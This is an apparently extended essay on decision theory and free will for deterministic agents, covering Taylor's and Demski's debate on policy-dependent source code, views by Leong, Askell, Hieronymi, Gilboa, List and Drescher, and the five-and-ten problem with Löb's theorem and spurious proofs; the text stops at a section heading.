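Demski objects that the coherent worlds may be too different from ours. He imagines the robot facing the fork many times. The left-hand path has always yielded 10, so the robot has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a program that would go right despite this experience, and a world that would have produced such a program. Perhaps in such worlds the right-hand path usually yields 100 and very rarely only 5. The robot then compares 10 with 100 and goes right.

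Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have the same problem, but worse. If the robot's program is known to pick the largest reward, and 10 is plainly more than 5, it is very strange to imagine *that* program going right. The robot could more reasonably conclude that it isn't a pure optimiser. If it intends to go right on the hundredth turn, it should expect to learn that its code contains something other than optimisation.

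Demski thought she had missed the point, and restated it more sharply. Suppose the robot considers a series of programs like its own, each with one built-in exception. The Nth of these "exception selves" goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than 1/N of them. Suppose also that the worlds that give rise to such programs vary so much that about one in ten is much better than anything available in reality. We should then expect about one of the first ten exception selves to live in such a world, and we can suppose it is the tenth.

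The robot goes left for the first few turns. By the tenth turn or so, it has gone right on less than a tenth of them, which is when the tenth exception self would go right. Going left now would prove that the robot is not that self and does not live in the wonderful world, while going right leaves both possibilities open. So it goes right until it has done so on more than a tenth of its turns, then goes left until the proportion drops below a tenth. It never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time. With payoffs of 10 and 5, it would earn about 9,500 over 1,000 turns instead of a possible 10,000.

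Demski admits to not being rigorous about how such a robot would reason, and Taylor had not given an exact decision procedure that would settle this. But if the robot does reason this way, it has imaginary control, because it treats going right as a way of living in a better world. If the engineer pushes it to the right, it gets 5 and the world does not change. The robot makes the same mistake as the picnicker with the barometer, with its own behaviour in place of the needle.

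Being paid 5 would not be enough to correct the robot's mistaken belief. The payment would rule out worlds in which the right-hand path pays more immediately, but not worlds in which the exception self benefits later or from another source. There are also always more exception selves with larger values of N.

A recent formal theory shows that experience may do little to correct beliefs of this kind. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that assign probabilities to whole "universes", each of which includes the agent's own policy as well as its surroundings. Like the robot, these agents can treat their own actions as evidence about the world they are in. If the true universe is among those they consider, they come to predict correctly what they will do and see, but experience need not correct their beliefs about actions they never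 take. An agent might believe that any departure from its habits would be catastrophic, and so never try a better path and find out. Demski's robot makes a different mistake, returning to the worse path because it imagines a marvellous world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in their most general setting, any set of deterministic policies, however poor, can be the best response to some set of beliefs that experience does not contradict.

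Taylor's fullest reply to Demski depends on what it means for the robot to have goals. She distinguishes the robot's idea of its utility function, U, from the utility function that its policy actually maximises, if there is one. Suppose the robot believes that it maximises U, which is higher the more it goes left, and it considers going right on the tenth turn. In the world it imagines, either going right maximises U, or the robot maximises something other than U, or it doesn't maximise anything. Logical counterfactuals require the first possibility, which Taylor finds the weirdest. She doubts that the other two are nearly as weird, though they may be weird too, because an agent with complicated goals probably has a different origin from one with simple goals.

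Demski said this made sense and that he found the approach more plausible than before, but he still expected the exception selves to defeat it. He seems to be right. Taylor's reply shows that the robot can more easily imagine being a different sort of agent than imagine a maximiser that fails to maximise, but it does not show that the different agent's rewards should count in favour of going right. Taylor accepts that her proposal has much in common with evidential decision theory, which values an act by what one should expect on learning that one did it. Demski's example relies on this way of valuing acts.

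### Which other program?

Another reader asked how the robot is supposed to pick B, since many programs would go right at the fork. Some always go right, some go right only on certain days, and some toss a coin. If nothing determines which of these programs the robot would have had, there seems to be no definite answer about what would have happened, and Taylor's advantage over nonrealism seems to disappear.

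Taylor agreed that the alternative program is underdetermined, but replied that this makes no difference in most decision problems and that in others one can assume a family of programs, though theoretical problems remain. At the fork, her reply works as long as the reward depends only on the path. The program that always goes right and the one that tosses a coin both get 5 if they take the right-hand path, so the robot needn't decide between them. But if the choice of program is evidence about the rewards, as in Demski's example, the robot does have to decide.

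Another suggestion was to change as little as possible by having the robot imagine a program A′ that is exactly like A except that it outputs "right" in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one specific form of her proposal. It identifies a single program, but A′ is itself an exception self, so the result depends on the world in which the robot places it. If the robot leaves the rest of the world unchanged, the right-hand path gives a reward of 5 and Demski's problem doesn't arise. But then the robot can't explain why the programmers wrote A′, since the real history led them to write A. Demski had predicted something like this when he said that Taylor's proposal might only move the contradictions back to the point where someone wrote the code. If the robot instead imagines a history that would have produced A′, the alternative is coherent again, but its rewards may again differ from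 the real ones.

The robot could also treat the change from A to A′ as an intervention, which needs no explanation of how A′ came about. That seems the most sensible way to value the right-hand path, but it means giving up Taylor's aim of considering only worlds that are lawful throughout.

Taylor has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she thought when she proposed it. A different kind of model later moved her back towards nonrealism, partly because nonrealism needs only one deterministic universe, while policy-dependent source code needs a collection of them.

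### "I have free will"

Chris Leong, who also writes on decision theory, liked the idea of policy-dependent source code but not Taylor's use of the term "free will". Taylor defended it by citing two encyclopedias, which describe free will as an ability to choose between courses of action and as a kind of control over one's actions. Leong answered that the control in her usage might be imaginary rather than real. Taylor replied that she was discussing a hypothetical agent that believes it has control. She said its beliefs include "I have free will", and not "I believe that I have free will".

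An ordinary belief illustrates the distinction. Someone who walks onto a frozen lake believes that the ice will hold. If she falls through, her belief was false, but the statement "I believe that the ice will hold" would still have been true, because it was only about her state of mind. She plans her route on the assumption that the ice will hold, not on the assumption that she believes it will. Similarly, the robot reasons from the premise that it can go left or right. It does not first inspect its own beliefs, find one about free will, and reason from that.

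Taylor's answer therefore settles what the robot believes and how the belief enters its reasoning. It also explains how she can use the words "free will" to describe the robot's point of view without claiming that the robot has free will. But it does not show that the belief is true, which was Leong's question. If anything, it makes that question more pressing, because "I have free will" could be false even when "I believe that I have free will" is true.

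Whether the robot's control is imaginary depends on the test. If the engineer pushes the robot to one side or the other and watches the reward, the robot passes, since its path makes a difference. It also passes if she rewrites its program and watches which way it goes. It fails if she restores the same program and observations and waits for it to go right, because it never will. By that test, the robot never had a second option. A nonrealist would say that the robot believed only that it didn't know its own output, not that it would pass the last test. A defender of policy-dependent source code would say that the test wrongly holds the program fixed. But then "I could have gone right" means that there is a coherent world in which a robot with another program goes right, and that robot may not be what the first one meant by "I".

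In a later exchange Leong questioned whether the robot has the belief at all, suggesting that it might be more accurate to say the robot models its situation *as though* it had free will. Someone who rounds every number in a sum to make it easier doesn't believe that the numbers are whole. This is a fair point about what can be inferred from behaviour. A robot that lists two options and compares them may be using the list as a convenience, and only more information about how it works would show whether it also believes that both options are real. But Taylor's thought experiment stipulates that the robot has the belief, so the point does not count against it.

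### Leong's constructed counterfactuals

Leong's own view starts from the idea that determinism leaves an agent only one option. In *Reference post trivial decision problem*, Leong calls a decision problem trivial if there is only one thing the agent can do. Answering "what should it do?" with "the only thing it can" is then correct but useless. Any problem that completely describes both the agent and its world is trivial, so the robot's problem becomes trivial once we write down A, the observations and the fork.

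A problem worth solving needs at least one counterfactual, and Leong thinks the person modeling the problem adds it. Causal decision theory adds one by intervening on the action, and functional decision theory by supposing that a program outputs something it does not. Leong's preferred method, from *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, is to erase information. One starts with the internally consistent worlds that fit what the agent knows. If there is only one, one removes assumptions from the description until there are several, then picks the best. The robot could erase the fact that its code is A. Both paths would then be consistent with the rest of what it knows, and it would go left to get the 10.

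Leong uses the example of a student with an important exam in a week to show the danger of mixing the complete description with the augmented one. The student reasons that the result has been settled since the beginning of time and goes to the beach. This reasoning mistakenly allows two choices but only one result. If we consider only what will actually happen, there is one result, but the student will also do only one thing. If we add counterfactuals so that the student can either study or go to the beach, we have to let the result vary too.

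This avoids the incoherent world as well as Taylor's proposals do, and it requires a weaker claim. The robot needs to claim only that a useful model of the fork contains a right turn, not that it really could have gone right. But it is hard to know what to erase. If the robot erases its code and keeps the paths and their rewards, it goes left. If it also erases the history that produced its code, it loses what it knows about the rewards and again faces the problem of Demski's exception selves. Leong has suggested that what counts as a valid counterfactual is at least partly a matter of social convention. But a robot whose convention was to erase the history too would earn 5 on some turns when it could have earned 10, so something besides convention must make it better to erase only the code.

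## An agent that believes it runs on a deterministic computer

The robot at the fork started from physics and then had trouble fitting choice into it. Taylor has also tried the reverse order, in what she calls a critical agential account. This account assumes that an agent can act, then introduces physics as a set of claims the agent can test. She argues that such an agent can believe, without contradiction, both that it acts freely and that it runs on a deterministic computer.

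"Agential" means that the account describes the world from the position of someone who observes, thinks and acts. "Critical" means that this agent treats its other beliefs as conjectures, which it gives up if they turn out to be incoherent or conflict with what it observes. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. Taylor points out that a test needs somebody able to carry it out, and that "able" already implies a kind of freedom.

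### Causes as things an agent could test

The simplest claims this agent can test have the form "If I take action A, I will immediately observe O." If such a claim is false, the agent can find out by taking A. Claims about causes get their meaning in the same way. For example, only an agent that can strike a match can refute the claim that striking it will light it.

A law of physics is a larger set of such claims. Suppose the agent chooses a height, drops an object from it, and reads a printout from a camera that recorded the object's position every millisecond. Constant gravity implies a particular printout for each height, so if the law fails anywhere in this set-up, some choice of height will reveal it. The agent can't use this test to find out whether gravity is the same everywhere.

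This resembles Menzies and Price's proposal about causes, but it better handles the case of an experimenter who always sets a barometer's needle to match the pressure. Taylor asks what an agent could do, not what it happens to do, and the experimenter could set the needle to low on a fine day and see that no storm followed. Causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon, which raises the tides, are harder to fit in. Taylor lets the agent believe things it can't test, but then tests no longer explain what those beliefs mean.

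People weighing up options also treat their actions much as if they came from nowhere. In Schwarz's example, Jack can get to town by bus for £2 or by chauffeured limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would advise him to hire it for that reason, because we assess an option by what would follow from it and ignore what would have led to it. Schwarz finds this puzzling, since we know that choices have causes.

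### "I will take action f()"

Let f be a function that the agent can compute and that outputs an action. For example, f might output "drink tea" on even dates and "drink coffee" on odd ones. On the 14th, the agent considers the statement "I will take action f()", works out that f outputs "drink tea", and drinks coffee. This makes the statement false, and the agent could do the same with any other function it can compute in time. Taylor concludes that no statement of this kind can be a law for the agent. She takes this to contradict a strong form of determinism, in which some known, computable function necessarily determines what the agent does.

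The agent does not have to defy f. It may like tea on even dates and follow f all its life, as long as it could do otherwise.

One of Taylor's readers objected that ordinary determinism doesn't require anyone to know the function f. Perhaps only the universe is large enough to compute it, and it finishes the computation at the moment the agent acts. Another reader said that a determinist would expect an agent to be able to refute some such forecasts but not others. Both objections seem correct. The agent could defy the tea-and-coffee rule because the rule had nothing to do with how the agent works. If f described the agent's program, it would also have to describe the agent computing f and trying to do the opposite.

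### What would show that the agent does not run on C

Suppose the agent suspects that it runs on a computer, C. At each moment C has a memory, an internal state, an input from a camera and an output to a motor. C keeps a record of all these, which the agent can read later. The agent can use the record to check that C has followed its program correctly, but it can't learn from this check whether it runs on C.

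Taylor therefore counts the belief "I run on C" as false if the agent could adopt a policy under which, at some time t, it would observe one thing while C received another, or take one action while C produced another. If no policy would lead to either mismatch, the agent "effectively runs on C". Taylor adds "effectively" because there may be more to running on a computer than matching it in observations and actions.

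The conditions cover every policy the agent could adopt, not just the one it adopts. A machine that plays back a recording of random movements could, by luck, match everything the agent does today. The agent still wouldn't be running on that machine, because if the agent had raised its other hand at noon, the recording would have carried on as before. The agent can follow only one policy today and can't check what would have happened under the others, so even a lifetime of matches wouldn't prove its belief that it runs on C, though one mismatch would refute it.

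An agent can effectively run on several computers at once if they have the same program and inputs, which matters when it deals with a twin. An agent that runs on a single computer, C, believes that C will output "left" if it goes left and "right" if it goes right. It also believes that C's program and inputs fix what C will output. The obvious way to look for a contradiction between these beliefs is to have the agent find out what C will output and then do something else.

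### Trying to get ahead of C

The agent could defy f because f gave an answer and stopped. C may never stop, so the agent has to pick a time t and simulate C for t steps. But the agent runs on C, so each step of the simulation takes C at least one step. Suppose it takes ten. If the agent starts at step 0 and simulates C up to step 1,000, it gets its answer at step 10,000, after it has acted. Even if each simulated step took only one real step, the simulation would finish at step 1,000, too late to change that step's output. Taylor concludes that the agent can't contradict its action, because it can't know what the action is before taking it.

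This holds for step-by-step simulation, but there are other ways to learn what a program will do. If C's program contains an instruction to output "left" at step 1,000 whatever else happens, the agent could read that line at step 20. If it then resolved to go right but saw the motor turn left, it would have to conclude either that it didn't run on C or that its resolutions didn't control its actions.

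Taylor considers a way around the delay. An engineer runs a copy of C on a much faster computer, sees what the copy does at time t, and tells the original before t. But the original then has an input that the copy lacked. For the copy to predict the original reliably, the engineer has to give it the same message. Since the message is supposed to report what the copy will do, she has to choose it before she knows whether it is true. A true message exists for some programs but not for others.

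| What the program does | After the message "you will go left" | After the message "you will go right" | True messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the path that pays more, which is the left | Goes left | Goes left | "You will go left" |
| Does as the message says | Goes left | Goes right | Either |
| Does the opposite | Goes right | Goes left | None |

The engineer can't tell the last program the truth about its next move, but this isn't a contradiction. She can still predict that move perfectly by choosing a message, running the copy with that message, and keeping the result to herself.

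Another attempted paradox is that if the agent's action and C's output both move the motor, one of the two causes seems superfluous. Taylor asks how the agent could change C's output at ten o'clock. It could wire up a circuit at nine that forces the output to be "left", and then its decision at ten will make no difference. Or it could leave the circuit alone, and then its decision at ten settles the output. Only one of the two decisions, the one at nine or the one at ten, can be the cause, so they never compete. If the agent does wire up the circuit, it runs on C "with one exception", in Taylor's terms, because it could decide on "right" at ten while C outputs "left".

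This answer depends on her definition of causes as things the agent could test. An engineer who cuts a wire in C just before ten will also change what the motor does, so C's circuits are a cause from the engineer's point of view. Someone who thinks causes are the same for everybody will still want to know how the agent's decision and the state of C's circuits are related.

### A man who defies every prediction

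In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell describes a human counterpart to the program that does the opposite of what is predicted. She imagines a machine that predicts with 99% accuracy what people will do next. If Bob, one of the test subjects, sees a predicted probability of at least 50% that he will do something, he doesn't do it. If the probability is lower, he does. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its prediction.

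Askell identifies three assumptions that can't all be true. The first is that some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process. The second is that some process, such as Bob's way of deciding, always does something other than what it is told it will do. The third is that someone can feed the prediction into that process. If all three were true, the prediction would have to be both right and wrong.

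People avoid the contradiction by giving up different assumptions in different cases. Computer scientists give up the perfect predictor when they use an argument of this form to show that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In the story of a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather before his parents were born, most people give up the assumption that he can rebel, and say that he must fail. One could also say that the machine and Bob will never communicate, perhaps because the machine breaks down whenever the researchers try. Askell finds this unsatisfactory, since nothing about Bob or the machine explains why it should break down. She is inclined to accept that nobody can always predict people like Bob, even with complete information about them and even if they never decide at random. She doesn't find this very worrying,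 because the prediction affects the behaviour being predicted.

Bob's success is not evidence that determinism is false, or even that he has free will. A lamp wired to turn off when a sensor reads "on" and to turn on when it reads "off" would prove the machine wrong just as reliably. The researchers, like the engineer with the fast copy, could also work out what Bob will do after seeing any given figure, as long as they don't tell him the result.

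Askell mentions a version in which Bob predicts himself. If he can't help forming an accurate prediction in the moment between intending to act and acting, he can never rebel against it. Similarly, the agent on C can defy a forecast that arrives early enough to influence its action, but a forecast that accounts for everything, including its wish to rebel, arrives too late.

### The belief and the freedom

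Some of Taylor's readers thought she had answered the wrong question. One argued that there can't be free will in a world with perfect predictors, so an agent there should ask what its program will make it decide rather than what to decide. This reader accepted that the program might imagine several outcomes and score them, which would give it an impression of choosing, but argued that someone could learn the result before C was switched on by studying the program or running it elsewhere. On this view, Taylor had shown only that *believing* in free will is compatible with determinism.

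Taylor answered that C never obstructs the agent. For example, C never turns the agent left when it tries to go right. This is true, and it distinguishes the agent from the woman with the paralysed arm, whose arm stayed still whatever she decided. But it doesn't show that the agent could have decided differently, which is what the reader doubted.

Another reader said that an outside view of the agent should override the agent's own, just as someone who feels like a million dollars but doesn't have a million in the bank isn't a millionaire. Taylor compared the two views to frames of reference in physics. An outside observer may measure her as moving more slowly than she thinks she is, and neither is mistaken. In the same way, whether something is determined depends on who is asking and when. A few days before writing her post, she believed it was not yet determined whether she would write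 it, and afterwards she believed it was. She thinks both beliefs were true. She also denies that anyone can take a view from nowhere, since every outside view belongs to some observer at another time and place.

The reader replied that determinism means the whole future is fixed at every moment, so the earlier belief was false. Relativity doesn't make everything relative either, since all observers measure the same speed of light. Taylor agreed that "determined" was a confusing word and suggested "already happened" instead. The reader accepted that whether something has already happened depends on when one asks, but couldn't see what this had to do with determinism.

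The readers have the stronger argument if "determined" has its usual meaning, because determinism doesn't become false for someone who is about to act. But Taylor calls a thing determined when it no longer depends on any future choice. In that sense, her post was not yet determined a few days earlier, even if physics had already fixed both the choice and the post. Her defence succeeds as a claim about dependence, but it leaves open whether the choice could have been different.

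The forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* takes the bleaker view that people are automatons who think they choose, and that making a decision is really a way of learning which possible world they live in. It compares them to passengers in an invisible car who keep updating their maps as new landscapes appear. The comparison leaves out the effect of the agent's reasoning on its output. A passenger, like the child with the toy steering wheel, could change her mind about the route without changing the car's course, but if an engineer changed the agent's reasoning about the two paths, C's output would change too.

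### Certain of a choice and still making it

Taylor thinks that if free will and determinism are compatible, it is because the agent's knowledge is limited. The example of the program that takes the path with the higher reward suggests that this requirement is too strict. The engineer can truthfully tell the program that it will go left, and it will still compare the rewards and go left because of them.

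Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that people are often certain they will do something and still have to decide to do it. A woman may be certain, for example, that she will marry her partner before she has decided to. To answer the objection that she is certain only because she has already decided, Hieronymi imagines a different woman, whose best friend is confident that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement and believes that she will. But the decision is momentous, and she hasn't yet come to see the reasons as her friend expects her to. When she does, she can decide to adopt without forgetting what her friend told her.

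Hieronymi thinks that philosophers who say otherwise have confused being certain of an outcome with thinking that nothing one does will affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% risk of a terminal illness that no decision of theirs can change, so the outcome is uncertain but not up to them. The woman, by contrast, is certain of her marriage even though it depends on her decision. Hieronymi therefore sees no need to assign predicting and deciding to separate standpoints, as philosophers influenced by Kant often do. The two still differ, because predicting means using evidence to answer "Will I?" and deciding means using reasons for acting to answer "Shall I?", but one person can do both at once.

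If she is right, Taylor needs to say only that the agent's future depends on its decision, regardless of who is observing or what they know, and not that the future is open from one standpoint and determined from another. Pereboom's conditions for deliberation require a stronger kind of openness, since they rule out certainty about one's own act.

### Gilboa's rational illusion

Gilboa (2008), in *Free Will*, calls free will a "rational illusion". His argument, which List quotes at length, doesn't depend on determinism. A rational person has to imagine worlds that differ in what he chooses, but he also has to notice obvious regularities in the world, including regularities in himself. Gilboa knows, for example, that he will prefer coffee to tea, and staying in the room to jumping out of the window. He can't avoid such knowledge, because he also needs to know how fast he can run and whether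 he keeps his New Year's resolutions. So when he compares staying with jumping, he has to treat as possible a world that he knows to be impossible. The illusion of free will consists in suspending what he knows about himself, and he can't choose rationally without it.

In *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, Gilboa warns theorists not to assume in their formal models that an agent knows its own choice. He still thinks that people's behavior can be predicted. In *Free Will and Determinism*, Gilboa (2013) observes that one can safely predict that somebody will pick up a $100 bill from a pavement within five days.

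The step from "I know I won't" to "it is impossible" is weak. Gilboa knows he won't jump, but he knows this because he can see what jumping would do to him and doesn't want that. If he wanted to jump, he would. This is different from knowing that the window is nailed shut. Hieronymi would say that the outcome is certain but still depends on his decision, so he has nothing to suspend.

List makes a similar reply with an example of his own. He doesn't drink alcohol, so his friends can predict with complete confidence what kind of drink he will order in a bar. It is still possible for him to order an alcoholic drink, though it would be irrational given his preferences.

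### List's case for real alternatives

According to List, an agent has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, or different courses of action it could take. And it must have causal control over its actions, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. List doesn't require the agent to control how it came to have those beliefs and desires, a demand he regards as unrealistic.

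List defends the second condition by asking what would happen to decision theory if the alternatives were illusory. Suppose an economist offers someone an apple, a banana and a coconut, and she takes the apple. When offered only the banana and the coconut, she takes the banana. If she never really has more than one option, the economist has to redescribe these results. In the first case, she falsely believes that she could take any of the three fruits, when she could only take the apple. The economist then has to find out what she believes about her options before recording anything, instead of just putting fruit on a table. List thinks that we should avoid this convoluted theory and accept that the options are real, just as physicists accept gravity because they can't explain falling objects without it.

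This shows that the illusion thesis creates a problem for economists, but a theory can be useful without being true in every detail. List allows that someone could consistently treat all unobservable things, including gravity, as useful fictions, and he objects only to singling out free will. But free will differs from gravity because determinism, if it is true, seems to count against alternative possibilities, while nothing else that physicists believe counts against gravity.

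List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a description of an agent's beliefs and goals fits two exact physical states of its circuits. Under the laws of physics, the agent will go left if it is in one state and right if it is in the other. Only one path is possible given the exact state, but both are possible given only the agent's beliefs and goals. List thinks the second sense of "possible" is the one that matters for free will, because we explain actions by beliefs and goals.

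The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *Once more* (2019), called List's view "frankly dualist". That seems unfair, since List does not add anything non-physical to the agent or suggest that choices break the laws of physics. But a sceptic can raise the related objection that the agent's circuits are in one exact state, and from that state it will go left. The state that leads to going right belongs to an agent with similar beliefs and goals but different circuits. A defender of policy-dependent source code had the same trouble explaining why the behaviour of a robot with a different program should show what the first robot could have done.

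Having two possibilities at a higher level is also not enough for free will. A spinning coin could land either way given only its speed and height, but it doesn't choose how it lands. The conditions of intentional agency and causal control are meant to exclude cases like this.

### Control as making a difference

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) explains causal control with a two-part test. A mental state is the difference-making cause of a person's action if she would not have acted without that state, and would act in the same way if she had it in similar circumstances. For example, List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote "yes". His intention is the difference-making cause because he would have kept his arm down without it, and would raise his arm again if he had the same intention at a similar meeting.

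The exact pattern of activity in his brain, which a sceptic might call the real cause, fails the first part of the test. If a few neurons had fired a moment later, he would probably still have intended to vote "yes" and raised his arm. The intention passes because it covers all the patterns that would have led him to raise his arm. This also offers an answer to the worry about C's circuits. The agent's decision and its physical state are the same process described at two levels, and the decision may explain the action better.

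List's test covers only the link from decision to act. The woman with the paralysed arm therefore fails it, and the child with the toy wheel passes even though she isn't steering the car.

List applies the same conditions to AI systems. He asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. He doesn't ask whether its algorithms are deterministic or whether it has some mysterious extra ingredient, since humans would lack that ingredient too. If someone wants to know why a self-driving car went through a junction when it could have stopped, a useful answer will probably mention how the car represented the situation and what it was trying to do. The system has causal control if its representations and goals sometimes explain its actions better than a description of the underlying algorithm does.

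To meet the condition of causal control, a system's actions would have to vary with those states, so finding the states inside it would not be enough. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and dates. One could check whether such states affect a model's actions by changing what the model represents and seeing whether it acts differently.

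List does not try to settle whether any current system has free will, but he does exclude some machines. Saying that a chess computer follows a fixed rule from each board position to the next describes it at least as well as saying that it considers its moves and chooses the best one for its goals. List therefore thinks that attributing free will to it would be over-interpretation, and he says the same of a thermostat. The robot at the fork would probably be excluded for the same reason, since "it takes the path with the higher number" explains everything it does.

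The agent on C is a harder case. List distinguishes two kinds of prediction. One treats something as a mechanism, as when astronomers predict an eclipse. The other treats someone as making sensible choices, as when we expect a friend to turn up for coffee. He thinks only the first kind would threaten free will, and only if it could also replace explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. The engineer with the fast copy can make predictions of the first kind about C. But if C's program is complicated, she may run the copy, see that it goes left, and have no idea why. List could then say that she still needs the agent's beliefs and goals to explain what it did.

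This has the awkward consequence that a system might seem to lose its free will as engineers came to understand its mechanism better. List partly answers this by treating the need for such explanations as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. A better understanding could then reveal that a system never had free will, but could not take it away. By the same reasoning, a system's belief that it is free does not settle whether it is, since List points out that one could have either free will or the experience of it without the other.

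### Choice from the outside

Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* defends a mechanical account of choice, starts at the opposite end from Taylor, with a machine in a universe where everything that will happen is settled once the machine starts up. He asks what would justify saying that the machine chooses. Suppose it contains the assertion that if it did X, Y would probably follow. One can ask whether that assertion is true, what goal the machine was pursuing when it acted, whether another action would have achieved the goal better, and whether the machine would have acted differently if it had contained a different assertion. Drescher calls it a choice machine if such questions have answers.

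Yudkowsky takes a similar view in *Possibility and Could-ness*. A simple planning program has to label its own basic actions as reachable, because otherwise it would have no plans to search through. It then works out what else is reachable from them. If throwing a rock is reachable, and a thrown rock would break the window, breaking the window is reachable too. On this view, "I could throw the rock" labels the throw as a starting point for the search, and determinism doesn't make that label a mistake.

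Taylor thinks Drescher has the order of definition wrong. He defines agency by how a machine's actions serve its goals, while she defines physics by what an agent could test. She also rejects his claim that everything is settled from the start, because she thinks it requires a view from nowhere. But she doesn't expect them to disagree about the result of any experiment.

The two accounts differ in what an agent can be wrong about. Taylor's agent can discover that it was mistaken about the consequences of its actions, or about running on C. It can't discover that it was mistaken about being able to act, because the account assumes that it can act. An observer who follows Drescher can also test for that mistake by changing what the machine believes about the paths and watching what it does. If the machine would still have gone left after believing that the right-hand path offered more, its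 comparison of the paths had no influence on where it went.

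## An agent that proves what it will do

Drescher's observer asks whether a machine would have gone right if it had believed that the right-hand path offered more. Some programs pass this test but still take the worse option, because they reason correctly about their own code and arrive at a misleading belief about the better option.

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the situation with two short programs. The universe program pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. The agent program spends a long time looking for proofs of "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", for any values of x and y. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Each program can refer to the other's code,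 so the agent can prove things about itself as well as about the bills.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, although one would expect it to find no proof in favour of the 5 and to take the 10.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can express claims about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P. Then it can also prove P.

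By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. We would like it to be able to do so for every P, since that only amounts to trusting its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is a contradiction. Proving that a contradiction is true if it has a proof amounts to proving that the system is consistent, so a system that could prove its own consistency could also prove a contradiction.

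Löb's argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then P." Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, and from L and the fact that L has a proof it can derive P. So P has a proof too, and we assumed that if P has a proof, P is true. We have shown that if L has a proof, then P, which is L itself. So L has a proof, and P follows.

### Why the agent takes the 5

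In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent searches for long enough to find it.
2. According to P, the 5 pays more than the 10, so the agent takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false.
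4. So if P has a proof, P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the agent's own formal system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

Every step is valid and P is true, but Demski and Garrabrant call the proof "spurious". The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the 5.

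The agent correctly believes that its payoff depends on which bill it takes, but it is wrong about what it would get for taking the 10. An engineer could show this by changing the program's output to "10" at the last moment, because the payoff would then be 10. The mistaken belief enters the calculation as the number y, which should describe the bill. But once the agent's system can prove that the agent will take the 5, it can prove any value of y. The robot at the fork could establish useful conditionals as long as it didn't know which path it would take, whereas this agent's conditionals about the 10 become useless while it is still choosing.

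Experience won't correct the mistake either, because the agent takes the 5, gets 5 as it predicted, and never finds out what it would have gotten by taking the 10.

People also make absurd predictions about things they would never do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the $10 and concludes that if she had taken the $5, she would have to be blind. This does her no harm, because she is taking the better bill anyway. The agent's equally absurd prediction does harm because it is about the better bill.

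An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a similar problem, since it has to divide zero by zero when it considers an action it is certain not to take. When an agent designed by Meulemans and colleagues considers an action to which its policy gives zero probability, it infers that it must be in a different universe from the real one. This gives it a definite answer, but not necessarily an accurate one, because it needs to know what the bill would pay in the real universe.

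### Finding the proof

The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument may confuse the existence of a proof of P with this particular agent's search finding one. Löb's theorem concerns whether a proof exists, but the agent acts only on a proof that its search finds.

This is a fair objection to the short version of the argument, but self-fulfilling proofs don't require an unlimited search. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that look only for proofs up to a fixed length, using a framework they checked with the proof assistant Lean. One of these programs takes an action only if it finds a proof that the program it is paired with will do the same. When it is paired with a copy of itself and the length limit is high enough, both programs find a proof and act, even though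 it might seem that both searches must fail because each program would be waiting for the other.

The order in which an agent searches for proofs can also matter. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) considers an agent that looks for a provable payoff for each action separately, keeps the first one it finds, and takes the action with the highest payoff. To prove that it will take the 5, this agent has to know that it would find a proof of "the 10 pays 0" before any proof that the 10 pays something else. If the argument worked without this knowledge, the agent could also use it to prove that it will take the 10, and its proof system would be inconsistent.

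Benson-Tilsen then supposes that an oracle tells the agent whether any given statement has a proof, so the agent finds any proof it looks for if one exists. Its choice depends on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tries for each action. For the two bills, with ties going to the 10, the results are as follows.

| First payoff tried for the 5 | First payoff tried for the 10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
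| 5 | 0 | The 5 |
| 0 | 0 | The 10 |
| 5 | 10 | The 10 |

In the middle row, the agent takes the right bill for a bad reason. It has proved that it won't take the 5, and therefore that taking the 5 would pay 0.

Trying short proofs first works in the simple problem, where it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value, but it may fail when the genuine proof is long. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a universe that carries out a long computation before it pays the 10. A spurious proof can leave out this computation, so it may be much shorter than a genuine proof, which has to follow the whole computation. The same post shows that someone who supplies an agent with proofs could steer it to a bad action using only valid ones.

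### The chicken rule

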